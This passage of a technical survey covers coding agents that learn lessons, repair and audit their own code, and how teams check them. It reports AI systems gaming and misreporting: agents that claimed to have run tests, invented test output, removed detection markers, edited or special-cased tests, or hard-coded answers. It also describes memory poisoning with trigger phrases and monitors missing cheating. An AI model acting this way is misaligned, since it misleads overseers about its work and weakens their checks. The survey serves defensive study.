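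| Note in the agent's memory or instruction file | The agent, when it starts a task or searches its notes | Somebody changes the code but not the note |
| Change to the agent's own code | The agent, in every task | A workaround for one model's weakness gets in the way of the next model |
| Further training | The model, in every answer | The project changes, but the model keeps its old habits |

A regression test is easy to check because it should fail on the faulty program and pass on the repaired one. Lessons learned through training are the hardest to check because they are spread across the model's parameters, where nobody can read or delete one separately. The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) describes SWE-RL, a method that trains models to repair code using records of past software changes. It lists overlap between projects among the reasons to be cautious about gains from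 such training.

In the archive service, the lesson is "resolve the path before checking it". A regression test could upload five file names to folder 42:

- The service must reject "../../config/settings", "..%2f..%2fconfig/settings" and "../421/invoice.pdf".
- It must accept "my%20photo.jpg" and "photos/../cover.jpg", and write both inside the folder.

This test protects only the upload route. The service may also restore backups, using separate code to unpack archives, and a static rule can find the same mistake there. Like the path traversal rule described earlier, it would trace file names from outside the program to file writes. However, the only sanitiser it would recognise is a function that resolves the full path and then compares it with the permitted folder. If the program decodes the name after that comparison, the rule would treat the name as unchecked again. It would therefore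 catch both a missing check and one that runs before decoding.

Before saving a test or rule as a lesson, the agent should run it on both the old code and the repaired code. The test must fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code, and the rule must give a warning only on the old code. Otherwise the new check might do nothing, like the 67 empty checks that Wu found in a personal-assistant agent.

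### How agents learn from their own runs

Some knowledge does not fit into a test or a rule, such as which database a project's tests need or where its developers keep old fixes. Agents store this as text, usually in six steps:

1. The system collects a trace of the run, including the files the agent read, its edits and the test results.
2. A model decides whether the run succeeded and which actions made the difference. Tests can often settle the first question but rarely the second.
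3. The model turns its explanation into general advice, ideally with the conditions under which it applies.
4. The system stores the advice, sometimes with a link to the trace.
5. When a new task arrives, the system retrieves notes from similar tasks and adds them to the prompt.
6. From time to time, it merges duplicates and removes notes that no longer help.

*Reflexion*, by Shinn and colleagues (2023), used a simple way of recording lessons. After a failed attempt, the model wrote a short reflection on what had gone wrong and read it before trying the same task again. With GPT-4, this raised the share of solved problems on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, from 80% to 91%. On a second set, where wrong programs more often passed the tests the model had written for itself, the share fell from 80% to 77%.

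In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) applied lessons to new tasks. Each lesson is a note with a title, a one-sentence description and the advice itself. The notes raised the share of SWE-bench Verified issues resolved from 34.2% to 38.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 54.0% to 57.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models also needed fewer steps.

A language model judged whether each run had succeeded, and in a check on web-shopping tasks it was right only 72.7% of the time. The agent's results hardly changed when the researchers simulated judges with accuracies from 70% to 90%. This is reassuring, but the simulation varied only the verdict, not the explanation of the cause.

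*Agentic Context Engineering*, by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), focuses more on maintaining the notes. Each note has an identifier and counters for how often the agent found it helpful or harmful. One model draws lessons from a run, another proposes small additions, and ordinary code merges them into the collection. A later step removes near-duplicates. The researchers report average gains of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial tasks.

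A more recent system, WikiTrace, lets the agent check a lesson against the run it came from. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) link each lesson to a summary of that run and to the full trace. They prompt the agent to open these when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed run. They tested the system on eight sets of tasks, such as household chores in a text game and customer service, but not on code repair.

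The average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the links as well. The links also reduced failures on tasks that the agent usually solved without memory, from 6.5% with the lessons alone to 4.5%. Some of these failures are due to chance, since the agent failed 9.7% of the same tasks when the researchers ran it again without memory. Adding the links increased the cost of each task by 17% compared with the lessons alone.

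### How much memory helps with repair

In software repair, the gains from memory have been smaller and less certain. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had the agent retry each of 181 failed repairs by GPT-5.4 mini in five ways. The last column counts successful retries that failed other tests the official fix passes.

| What the agent saw on the retry | Fixed the bug, by its own tests | Successful retries that failed other tests |
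|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 29.8% | 3 of 54 |
| A transcript of the failed attempt | 39.2% | 11 of 71 |
| A lesson the model wrote from the transcript | 37.2% | 3 of 67 |
| A digest of the test results | 35.4% | 9 of 64 |
| The lesson and the digest | 39.8% | 16 of 72 |

None of the gains over a plain retry was statistically significant. Writing a lesson required an extra model call but worked no better than using the transcript, at least on the bug's own tests. Agents that saw detailed test results may have tailored their patches to those tests, which would explain why more of their patches failed other tests. The counts are small, but they support running the full test suite after a retry.

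Part of the apparent gain came from agents giving up less often. In a plain retry, 31% of runs ended without any change to the source code, compared with 14% when the agent had the transcript. The study allowed only eight steps per attempt, and an agent with more steps might gain less from the transcript.

Ye and colleagues studied second attempts at the same bug, but a repair loop also needs lessons that help with the next bug. *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) built histories of earlier tasks from the same projects and tested five memory systems. On 133 tasks that the agent had usually failed, success rose from 35.3% without memory to at most 42.6%. On 50 tasks that it had usually solved, memory helped slightly when the history contained only related tasks. When the history also included unrelated tasks, as a real project's would, average success fell from 94.0% to 93.5%.

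The usually solved tasks were a sample from 211, so the two results can be weighted by how common each kind of task was. With this weighting, memory added roughly 2.3 percentage points overall with a related history and roughly 1.0 with a mixed one. These figures suggest that most of the benefit on hard tasks disappears when results are averaged across all tasks.

Chen and colleagues also gave the agent the full records of its earlier work instead of notes. It took about a third fewer steps, probably because the records preserved details that the notes left out. But on the harder tasks it processed two and a half to five times as much text.

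Even a lesson known to be useful may add little. *VibeMemBench* (2026) selected 111 coding tasks for which a lesson from the project's history had helped one model. The same lessons raised the success rates of four of five other models by 1.1 to 4.5 points, but every confidence interval included zero. When four existing memory systems had to find useful material in the same histories, 11 of 12 combinations of system and model did no better than the model without memory.

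The memory systems usually found relevant history but presented it badly. For one task, the useful lesson was five lines long, but a memory system supplied 334 lines about another bug. The agent solved the task in all four runs without memory and failed every time with those 334 lines. Deleting lines at random from such records helped almost as much as deleting the instructions that seemed misleading, so the main problem appears to be the records' length. Ye and colleagues cite research finding that instruction files did not generally improve coding agents' success and raised costs by more than 20%.

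### How stored lessons go wrong

A wrong diagnosis does more damage once an agent has stored it, because it can misdirect many later repairs. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, studied agents that learned only from failed runs and did not know how those runs had been scored. The lessons helped when the agents retried the same tasks, but rarely on new ones. Reviewers found that the agents had recorded the wrong cause in 24.6% to 53.2% of the updates to their notes, depending on the model and task.

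Agents also recorded lessons without the conditions under which they applied. One agent that had to go back before starting a new search recorded that it should always go back from a results page. In the archive service, an agent might turn "resolve the path before checking it" into "decode all input before checking it". Following that advice on the login page could lock out anyone whose password contains "%20". Chen and colleagues found a similar problem in MemDev-Bench. Among the 115 failures they traced to memory, the most common mistake was applying an old fix to the wrong component or stage.

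Zhao, Zhang and colleagues kept only the lessons that reviewers had verified, but in four of five comparisons, results on new tasks were no better than without any notes. Many of the verified lessons were tied to details of the original task. Access to official scores helped a little, and learning from successful runs helped much more. Ouyang and colleagues, by contrast, found failures useful, but their agent also learned from successes. A repair loop should probably record what worked as well as what went wrong.

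Repeated rewriting can damage even good lessons. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, began with 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without notes. They gave the model the correct solutions and had it update its notes after each puzzle. By the tenth round, its accuracy on those puzzles had fallen from 100% to 52.6%. Accuracy stayed at 100% when the model wrote its notes from all the same solutions at once, so the damage came from the rewriting.

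A model can also lose detail in a single rewrite of its notes. While testing an earlier memory method, Zhang, Hu and colleagues saw a model shrink its notes from 18,282 tokens to 122. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model had reached with no notes. Their own method therefore avoids full rewrites. A system can also keep the original traces so that it can rebuild a damaged note.

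Finally, an outsider can plant a false lesson. In *AgentPoison* (2024), Zhaorun Chen and colleagues added malicious examples to the memories of several kinds of agent. Although the examples made up less than 0.1% of each memory, the attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on average when a request contained a chosen trigger phrase. Performance on ordinary requests hardly changed, so routine tests would probably have missed the attack.

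That study assumed that the attacker could write to the memory directly. With a repair agent, an attacker might need only to file a bug report. The report could claim that names from the mobile app have passed a security check, so the archive service doesn't need to check them again. If the agent stored this as a lesson, a later repair could remove the check. Each note should therefore record its source, and the agent should never store a stranger's text as a lesson without independent evidence.

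### Agents that change an agent's instructions or code

Some systems use lessons to change how an agent works. *VIGIL* (Cruz, 2025) describes a second agent that reads the first agent's logs, diagnoses problems and proposes repairs. Fixed rules give each event an emotional label, such as relief for a success or frustration for a failure, with an intensity that halves every 12 hours. The labels serve only to give recent and serious problems more weight. VIGIL then sorts the events into strengths, opportunities and faults.

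VIGIL can rewrite only a marked section of the first agent's instructions, and it cancels any change that alters protected text. It proposes code changes for somebody to apply. It must complete its steps in a fixed order, so it cannot propose a patch before making a diagnosis.

Cruz tested VIGIL on a reminder agent built for the test. The agent told users that a reminder was set before the server had confirmed it, and confirmation took 97 seconds on average. VIGIL proposed that the agent wait for the server's receipt. After the changes, premature messages fell from 12 out of 12 to none, and the average delay fell to 8 seconds. Cruz does not explain the shorter delay, and waiting for a receipt would not make it arrive sooner.

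During the test, VIGIL's own diagnostic tool crashed because of a mismatch between two functions. VIGIL reported the exact error and suggested two fixes, and the tool worked after someone corrected the code by hand. Cruz calls this self-repair, but VIGIL only diagnosed the fault. The evidence for the whole system comes from one artificial agent with 12 events. A simple check for missing receipts would probably have found the same problem.

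The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, rewrites its own code. It keeps a collection of coding agents that all use the same language model. In each round, it picks one, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants. The chosen agent receives records of its past performance and changes its own code to try to improve its score. The system tests the new version on coding tasks and keeps it if it can still edit code.

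Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. The improvements included better tools for viewing and editing files, and a way to compare several attempted solutions. Because the system chose its agents by their scores on these tests, some of the gain may come from fitting the tests. But the improved agents also did better with other language models, so the changes had some general value.

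The researchers also found agents that falsely claimed to have run tests and even made up test output. They added a check that relied on special markers in the record of tool use, then asked the system to reduce these false claims. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, against its instructions, without solving the problem. The researchers could discover this because they had kept a record of every change.

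### Testing a lesson before keeping it

An agent can test a lesson by replaying old tasks with and without it:

1. It selects past failures that the lesson should prevent, some related tasks it has not learned from, and some tasks it already solves.
2. It runs each task several times with the lesson and several times without, starting from the same code.
3. It counts the failures that became successes and the successes that became failures.
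4. It keeps the lesson only if the gains outweigh the harm.

The third step needs both counts because an average can hide the tasks that a lesson spoils. As with repeated repair, a lesson can fix fewer tasks and spoil more when the agent already does well. If an agent solves 90% of its tasks, a lesson helps overall only if the share of failures it fixes is more than nine times the share of successes it spoils. On easy tasks, it may therefore make sense to retrieve notes only after a first attempt fails.

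A few runs are not enough to judge a lesson. *VibeMemBench* compared four runs with each lesson against four without. If an agent solves a task half the time and the lesson has no effect, there is still a 36% chance that more of the runs with the lesson will succeed. An agent that tried many lessons and kept those that seemed to help would collect many useless ones. A fair test needs more runs, a margin that would rarely occur by chance, and new tasks for the final comparison.

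SkillOpt, one of three methods that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested, keeps a change to its instructions only if the change improves results on a separate set of tasks. Perhaps because of this rule, its performance on new tasks varied less than that of the other two methods. It still improved little, so a method that uses a test to block harmful lessons still needs a way to find good ones.

Where mistakes are expensive, people may need to approve lessons too. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) draw recommendations from agents that help run X-ray instruments at Argonne National Laboratory in the US. Under these recommendations, an agent may propose a lesson, but it takes effect only after evaluation, expert review and approval. Each version has a record of its origin, so that staff can return to an earlier one.

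A lesson that passes its tests can still become outdated, so the system should link it to the code it concerns and repeat the tests when that code or the agent's model changes. If a lesson can be written as a regression test or a static rule, the agent should usually convert it and delete the note. For example, "Resolve the path before checking it" is more reliable as a rule that runs on every file than as advice that an agent may fail to retrieve.

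## When the same system writes, repairs and audits the work

An agent that writes a test to record a lesson also decides what the test checks. In many repair loops, one model writes the code, repairs it and audits the result, so a mistaken assumption can go unnoticed at every step. If the model that built the archive service assumes that file names arrive already decoded, it may overlook the encoded attack in the original code, the patch and the audit.

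This arrangement carries four separate risks:

- **Shared blind spots.** The auditor misses the encoded attack for the same reason the author did.
- **Favouring one's own output.** The auditor is able to find the flaw but rates the patch too highly because the patch is its own.
- **Adapting the fix to the check.** The repairer makes the patch handle the file names in the test without making the service safe.
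- **Weakening the check.** The repairer edits or removes the test, so that a bad patch passes.

### Shared blind spots

Suppose two reviewers examine the same faulty patches. The first misses a share *m*₁ of them and the second a share *m*₂. The correlation ρ between their misses is 0 if a miss by one reviewer says nothing about the other, and 1 if they miss exactly the same patches. The share that both miss is:

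P(both miss) = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) · *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the same formula for two models that accept the same false claim.

If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults and their errors are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If their errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, both miss another 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 8%, or 12% in total. The second reviewer then catches only 40% of the faults that the first missed, compared with 80% if their errors were independent. A weaker second reviewer that misses 40% of faults would do about as well if its correlation with the first were only 0.2.

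The best-known evidence that separate authors make the same mistakes comes from human programmers. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. The method assumes that the versions fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

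The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, while independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 126 such tests. In two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Programs from both universities shared faults, so being taught at the same university does not explain them. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

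The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Some supporters of the technique criticised the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of misdescribing it.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gave the same specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. The 48 programs that passed the first 200 tests failed together in 429 of a million further tests, compared with about 115 expected. Many made the same geometry mistake. To find the smallest circle around three points, they used the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller one is sometimes enough.

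Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, more than half of all failures came from one poor program. The other two members of a group could outvote it, but voting does little when most of the group makes the same mistake.

Language models also share mistakes outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often agree even when both are wrong, and that more accurate models agree more. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that in a test on Colombian law, models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation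 of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

These three studies measure agreement in different ways, and none involved code review, so a team has to measure ρ on its own code.

### What a different model adds

Having another company's model do the audit may do little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families on true and false claims, training simple classifiers to detect from each model's internal activations whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so a model's accuracy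 seems to matter more than which company built it.

A reviewer that can rewrite code may also break it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 review their own and each other's solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewer could not run the code and returned either the original program or a revised one.

| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before | Correct after | Failing programs fixed | Working programs broken |
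|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

GPT-5.5 fixed as many of Claude's failing programs as Claude did, but it broke 13 working ones, over four times as many as Claude. Even the best pairing did no better than Claude alone and cost about twice as much. A reviewer that could only accept or reject a patch would not have broken those 13 programs, which is a good reason not to let the auditor edit the code.

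*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured only error detection. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 short code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by Claude in new sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found about 52%, which was not significantly fewer than the mixed pair found, so part of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from adding a different model.

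The two models found partly different errors. Of the errors that at least one model found in a single review, both found only 41%. A program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors, and Song did not check its accuracy by hand, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

### Favouring one's own output

Favouritism is hard to measure because a model that prefers its own code may be right. As *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out, a strong model could correctly choose its own answer every time against a weak opponent.

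*Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) measured self-preference by comparing several judges. Each judge chose the better of two solutions to a short Python problem without knowing who had written them. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose its own solution over DeepSeek-V3's 75.2% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had written neither, chose Claude's 63.4% of the time. This difference of 11.8 percentage points was the only clear case of self-preference in the four pairings tested. GPT-5 favoured its own code over DeepSeek's by just 0.4 points more than Gemini did.

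Claude's preference disappeared when the researchers removed comments and documentation from the code and gave local variables neutral names. Claude also tended to choose the better-documented solution when it had written neither, so the preference may simply be for documentation. When asked whether a single solution was their own, the models were right 49–58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the judges were small or fast models and the programs were very short, so a stronger model might recognise its own work more often.

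Reviewing a patch in the same conversation that produced it can make a model worse at telling working patches from failing ones. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for SWE-bench issues and then rate whether the patches were correct. The AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, was 0.99 when models rated the patch in a new conversation, 0.92 in the next turn of the original conversation, and 0.89 in the same response as the patch. Merely telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect.

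The bias was strongest for bad patches. In one security test, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch that implemented hidden malicious instructions. Tests that give an auditor code it didn't write will miss most of this bias and overstate how reliably it audits its own work.

Song found a much smaller benefit from reviewing in a new session. The review score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that were correct, was 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the original one, a difference that could be due to chance. A second review in the original session lowered the score to 21.7%. Starting a new session requires almost nothing extra, so a repair loop should do so for every audit, although the model will still have the same blind spots. Mierczuk and colleagues also averaged each model's grades with the other's, because the two models differed systematically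 in how they graded their own patches.

### Adapting to a check, or weakening it

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes writing code to suit the visible tests from changing whatever decides if the code is correct. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured both in *ImpossibleBench*. They took tasks from existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written description. For example, a test might expect 3 where the description implies 2. They told the agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if the two conflicted, so any agent that passed had cheated.

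Researchers changed a single expected value in the tests for a set of coding tasks, which left no honest way to pass. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks based on SWE-bench, but on only 2.9% of those based on short competition problems. On the SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models mostly special-cased them, writing code that gave the expected answer only for the tested input. The rates should be lower in ordinary repair work, because these models are more than a year old and the tasks were impossible to pass honestly.

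More recent agents still do much better on tests they can see. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a file parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked one feature at a time. The hidden tests combined features but required nothing beyond the written description. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, yet Claude Code scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden ones. The gap tended to grow with program size. One agent, asked to write a compiler, instead wrote a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests.

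The programs worked much worse than their visible test results suggested, and longer searches for a solution did not reliably close the gap. The researchers call this whole gap reward hacking, which is too strong, because a programmer acting in good faith can also build features that work separately but fail together.

#### How training can favour the grader

Training may make the problem worse. Developers often train coding models by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores each attempt and rewards the good ones. The model could learn to do what its developers want or what the grader rewards, and its behavior would look the same either way as long as the two match.

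Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents saying the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

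| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The later version's behaviour depended far more on what it expected the grader to favour. Across 14 coding tests, its coding style also moved towards those expected preferences as training went on, although the trend varied between tests. These were unreleased versions of an older model, so the percentages do not describe current products. But if a repair agent has learned to satisfy graders, an auditor it can predict is a weaker safeguard against that behaviour than against honest mistakes.

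#### Protecting the tests

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the agents, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks because they had lost useful information. Read-only access to the tests restored that performance and prevented the agents from editing them, but did not stop special-casing. A sensible compromise is to give the repairer some tests and keep others for the final decision. For the archive service, the repairer might see the test for the plain "../" attack but not the tests for its encoded variants.

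The final tests should run from a copy that the repairer cannot change. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a coding agent, classes edits to protected tests as ineffective. Edits to unprotected tests can still remove a safeguard from the project. The program that runs the tests needs the same protection, because an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment got a perfect score by disabling a detector. The loop should also regularly confirm that each check still rejects a program known to be faulty.

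Agents also need an acceptable way to report that a test is wrong. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and ask a person to step in, GPT-5's cheating rate on tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. The option reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Clear instructions also helped. On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated over 85% of the time under a loosely worded prompt, but 1% of the time when the prompt told it to stop and explain any faulty test.

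Asking another model to spot cheating is less dependable. These monitors caught 86–89% of the attempts on short problems but only 42–65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) uses two detectors: one examines the submitted code, and the other looks for edits to the test files. They examine different evidence and can disagree, which is a reason to run both.

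### The case for self-audit

Despite these risks, a model's audit of its own work can be useful, because it costs little, can cover every change, and finds real faults. When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own programs in the study by Xiang and colleagues, the share that were correct rose by 12.9 percentage points, at an extra cost of about 12 cents per task. In Madduru's case study, the agent traced two of its own five faults to their causes from a single symptom and fixed the underlying design.

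In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested current models on harder cases. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed 90 patches that various agents had written for Django, a web framework. All the patches passed the project's ordinary benchmark tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The reviewers could run the code and write their own tests. They reviewed each patch at three effort settings, which control how much work the model does before answering.

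| Model | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Wrong patches accepted, high effort | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 8.6 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 3.2 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 0.5 cents |

Across all models and settings, the reviewers rejected 41% of the wrong patches and 9% of the correct ones. About one in six of agents' passing Django patches is wrong. At that rate, a reviewer with those error rates would reduce the share of wrong patches among those accepted from 17% to 11%. That improvement is useful and costs a few cents, but it is far too small to justify removing every other check. The measured miss rates may be too high, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original issue may not have required what the stricter test checked.

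Engineers can also check an audit's findings directly when success is easy to recognise. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company's strongest models continually test the containment around its training runs, which no longer have live internet access. If a model finds a gap, engineers can reproduce it and close it, so a false report from a biased or mistaken tester would not convince them for long. A clean result is much weaker evidence, both here and in an audit of the archive service, because the tester may have missed a problem or failed to report it.

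### Measuring an auditor with planted faults

To judge what a clean audit is worth, a team needs to know how often the auditor misses a fault. It can find out by planting faults on purpose:

1. The team makes an isolated copy of the code and adds known faults, such as reversing the decoding and the check in the archive service. It also leaves some code unchanged.
2. The auditor reviews the copy as it would any other code, without knowing which parts the team has changed.
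3. The team counts the planted faults that the auditor found and the sound passages that it wrongly rejected.
4. It deletes the copy, so that no planted fault can reach users, and repeats the test whenever the model or its instructions change.

If the auditor finds 45 of 60 planted faults, its catch rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 63% to 84%. If it also finds 30 real faults in the original code, the best estimate is that the code contained about 40, so about ten are still undetected. An auditor that finds all 30 of 30 planted faults could still have a true miss rate of nearly 10%.

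The same test can measure how much a second auditor adds. Suppose two auditors each miss 20 of 100 planted faults, and 12 of those are the same. The joint-miss formula then gives ρ = 0.5. The team could compare a different model, a fresh session of the same model and a fuzzer as the second auditor, and choose whichever leaves the fewest faults undetected.

These estimates hold only if the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones, and difficulty can vary widely. A team that planted only obvious faults could conclude that its auditor was nearly perfect. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), 12 models reviewed matched correct and faulty versions of hardware designs. All but one model missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, though they also rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. The Claude reviewers, by contrast, missed at least 45% of the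 wrong Django patches.

Real faults from the project's history are a better choice, particularly ones that earlier reviews missed, as long as the auditor can't look up the fix. Patches that passed the usual tests but later proved wrong are also useful. The auditing model should not write all the faults, because it is unlikely to plant a mistake that it doesn't recognise as one.

### Sampling by people

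Human reviewers can provide a check that does not depend on the models, but what they catch depends on which patches they read. If they see only the patches on which two models disagree, they will never see a mistake that both models share. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Reviewers should therefore also read a random sample of the patches that every automatic check approved.

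A small sample can reveal a common problem. If 5% of accepted patches are wrong, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. The same sample would probably miss a fault that affects one patch in a thousand, so sensitive code, such as login handling, needs a larger share of the review. Reviewers miss faults too, and a team can plant faults to measure how many they catch. They may catch more if they examine a patch before reading the agent's explanation, which could lead them into the same mistake as the agent.

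In practice, it is hard to get people to read the patches. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research finding that many AI-written pull requests receive no review, and that agents do much of the reviewing on the rest. When people do take part, they often guide the agent instead of checking its code independently. A team that cannot read every patch closely would probably learn more by having someone test and understand a small random sample than by skimming them all.

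## What agents may change without approval, and how damage is limited

Few teams can read every patch closely, so they have to decide which changes an agent may make alone. The answer depends on how far each change goes:

- Opening a pull request adds a proposal and leaves the program as it was.
- Merging makes the patch part of the main version of the code.
- Deploying puts that version into service, where it can affect users.

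An agent could open 50 pull requests for the archive service overnight without affecting any uploads. But many projects deploy automatically after every merge, so the decision to merge is a person's last chance to stop a bad patch. Most companies that describe their agents as autonomous still leave that decision to people.

### Who merges the patches

The coding agent Devin does a lot of repair work unattended. According to Cognition's *Closing the Agent Loop* (2026), when another bot comments on a pull request, for instance because a test has failed or a scanner has found a vulnerability, Devin writes a fix and adds it to the same pull request. This repeats until the automatic checks pass, and then a person reviews the pull request. Cognition advertises "no human in the loop for mechanical fixes", and it counts some real bugs as mechanical, such as missing checks for empty values.

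Bugbot, a review agent from the coding-tool company Cursor, can also fix the problems it finds in a pull request. Kaplan reports in *Closing the code review loop with Bugbot Autofix* that more than 35% of these fixes are merged into the pull request. This rate measures what users accept, which may include some wrong fixes and leave out some correct ones. Users normally merge each fix with a command, but they can let the agent push fixes to the branch with no interaction, according to Cursor's *Bugbot Autofix*. Even then, the fix reaches only the branch under review, which still has to be merged into the main version.

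GitHub's agent responds to a security alert by writing a fix, rerunning the scan and opening a draft pull request, usually within two to four minutes (GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026)). GitHub's *Remediate Code Quality findings with agentic autofix* (2026) describes an extension to batches of up to 25 code-quality findings, with a person reviewing and merging the fixes. Microsoft introduced Agentic Autofix for its Azure DevOps platform on 21 October 2026, and Microsoft's *Azure DevOps Blog* says that the customer's team makes the final decision on what to merge. The documentation for an earlier preview, Microsoft's *Copilot Autofix for code scanning*, warns that fixes may be incorrect, incomplete or insecure. A clean rescan does not rule this out, because a scanner can accept an inadequate check.

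Results vary with the task. In *Teaching an agent to auto-fix bugs*, Sechyn, an engineer at Linear, which makes software for tracking work, describes two jobs he gave the company's agent. One is removing dead feature flags, which are switches for features that every user now has. The agent gets this right nearly every time, and Sechyn reviews and merges the result. The other is repairing background tasks when a monitor finds that more than 0.2% of runs are failing. The agent produces the correct fix for these about a third of the time, so Linear requires it to show that it understands the problem before it attempts a fix. When it can't fix the bug, its investigation still saves an engineer time.

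At the travel company Navan, an agent called Sherlock traces production errors to their source and writes fixes. Its pipeline ends when it creates a pull request, and merging is a separate decision. *From Bug Report to Pull Request* (Milev, Kanagala and Cholette, 2026) reports that Sherlock resolved 41 of 100 tickets in nine minutes on average, compared with 4.2 hours by hand. The paper counts a ticket as resolved once Sherlock has created a pull request, so the 41% doesn't measure how many fixes were correct or deployed.

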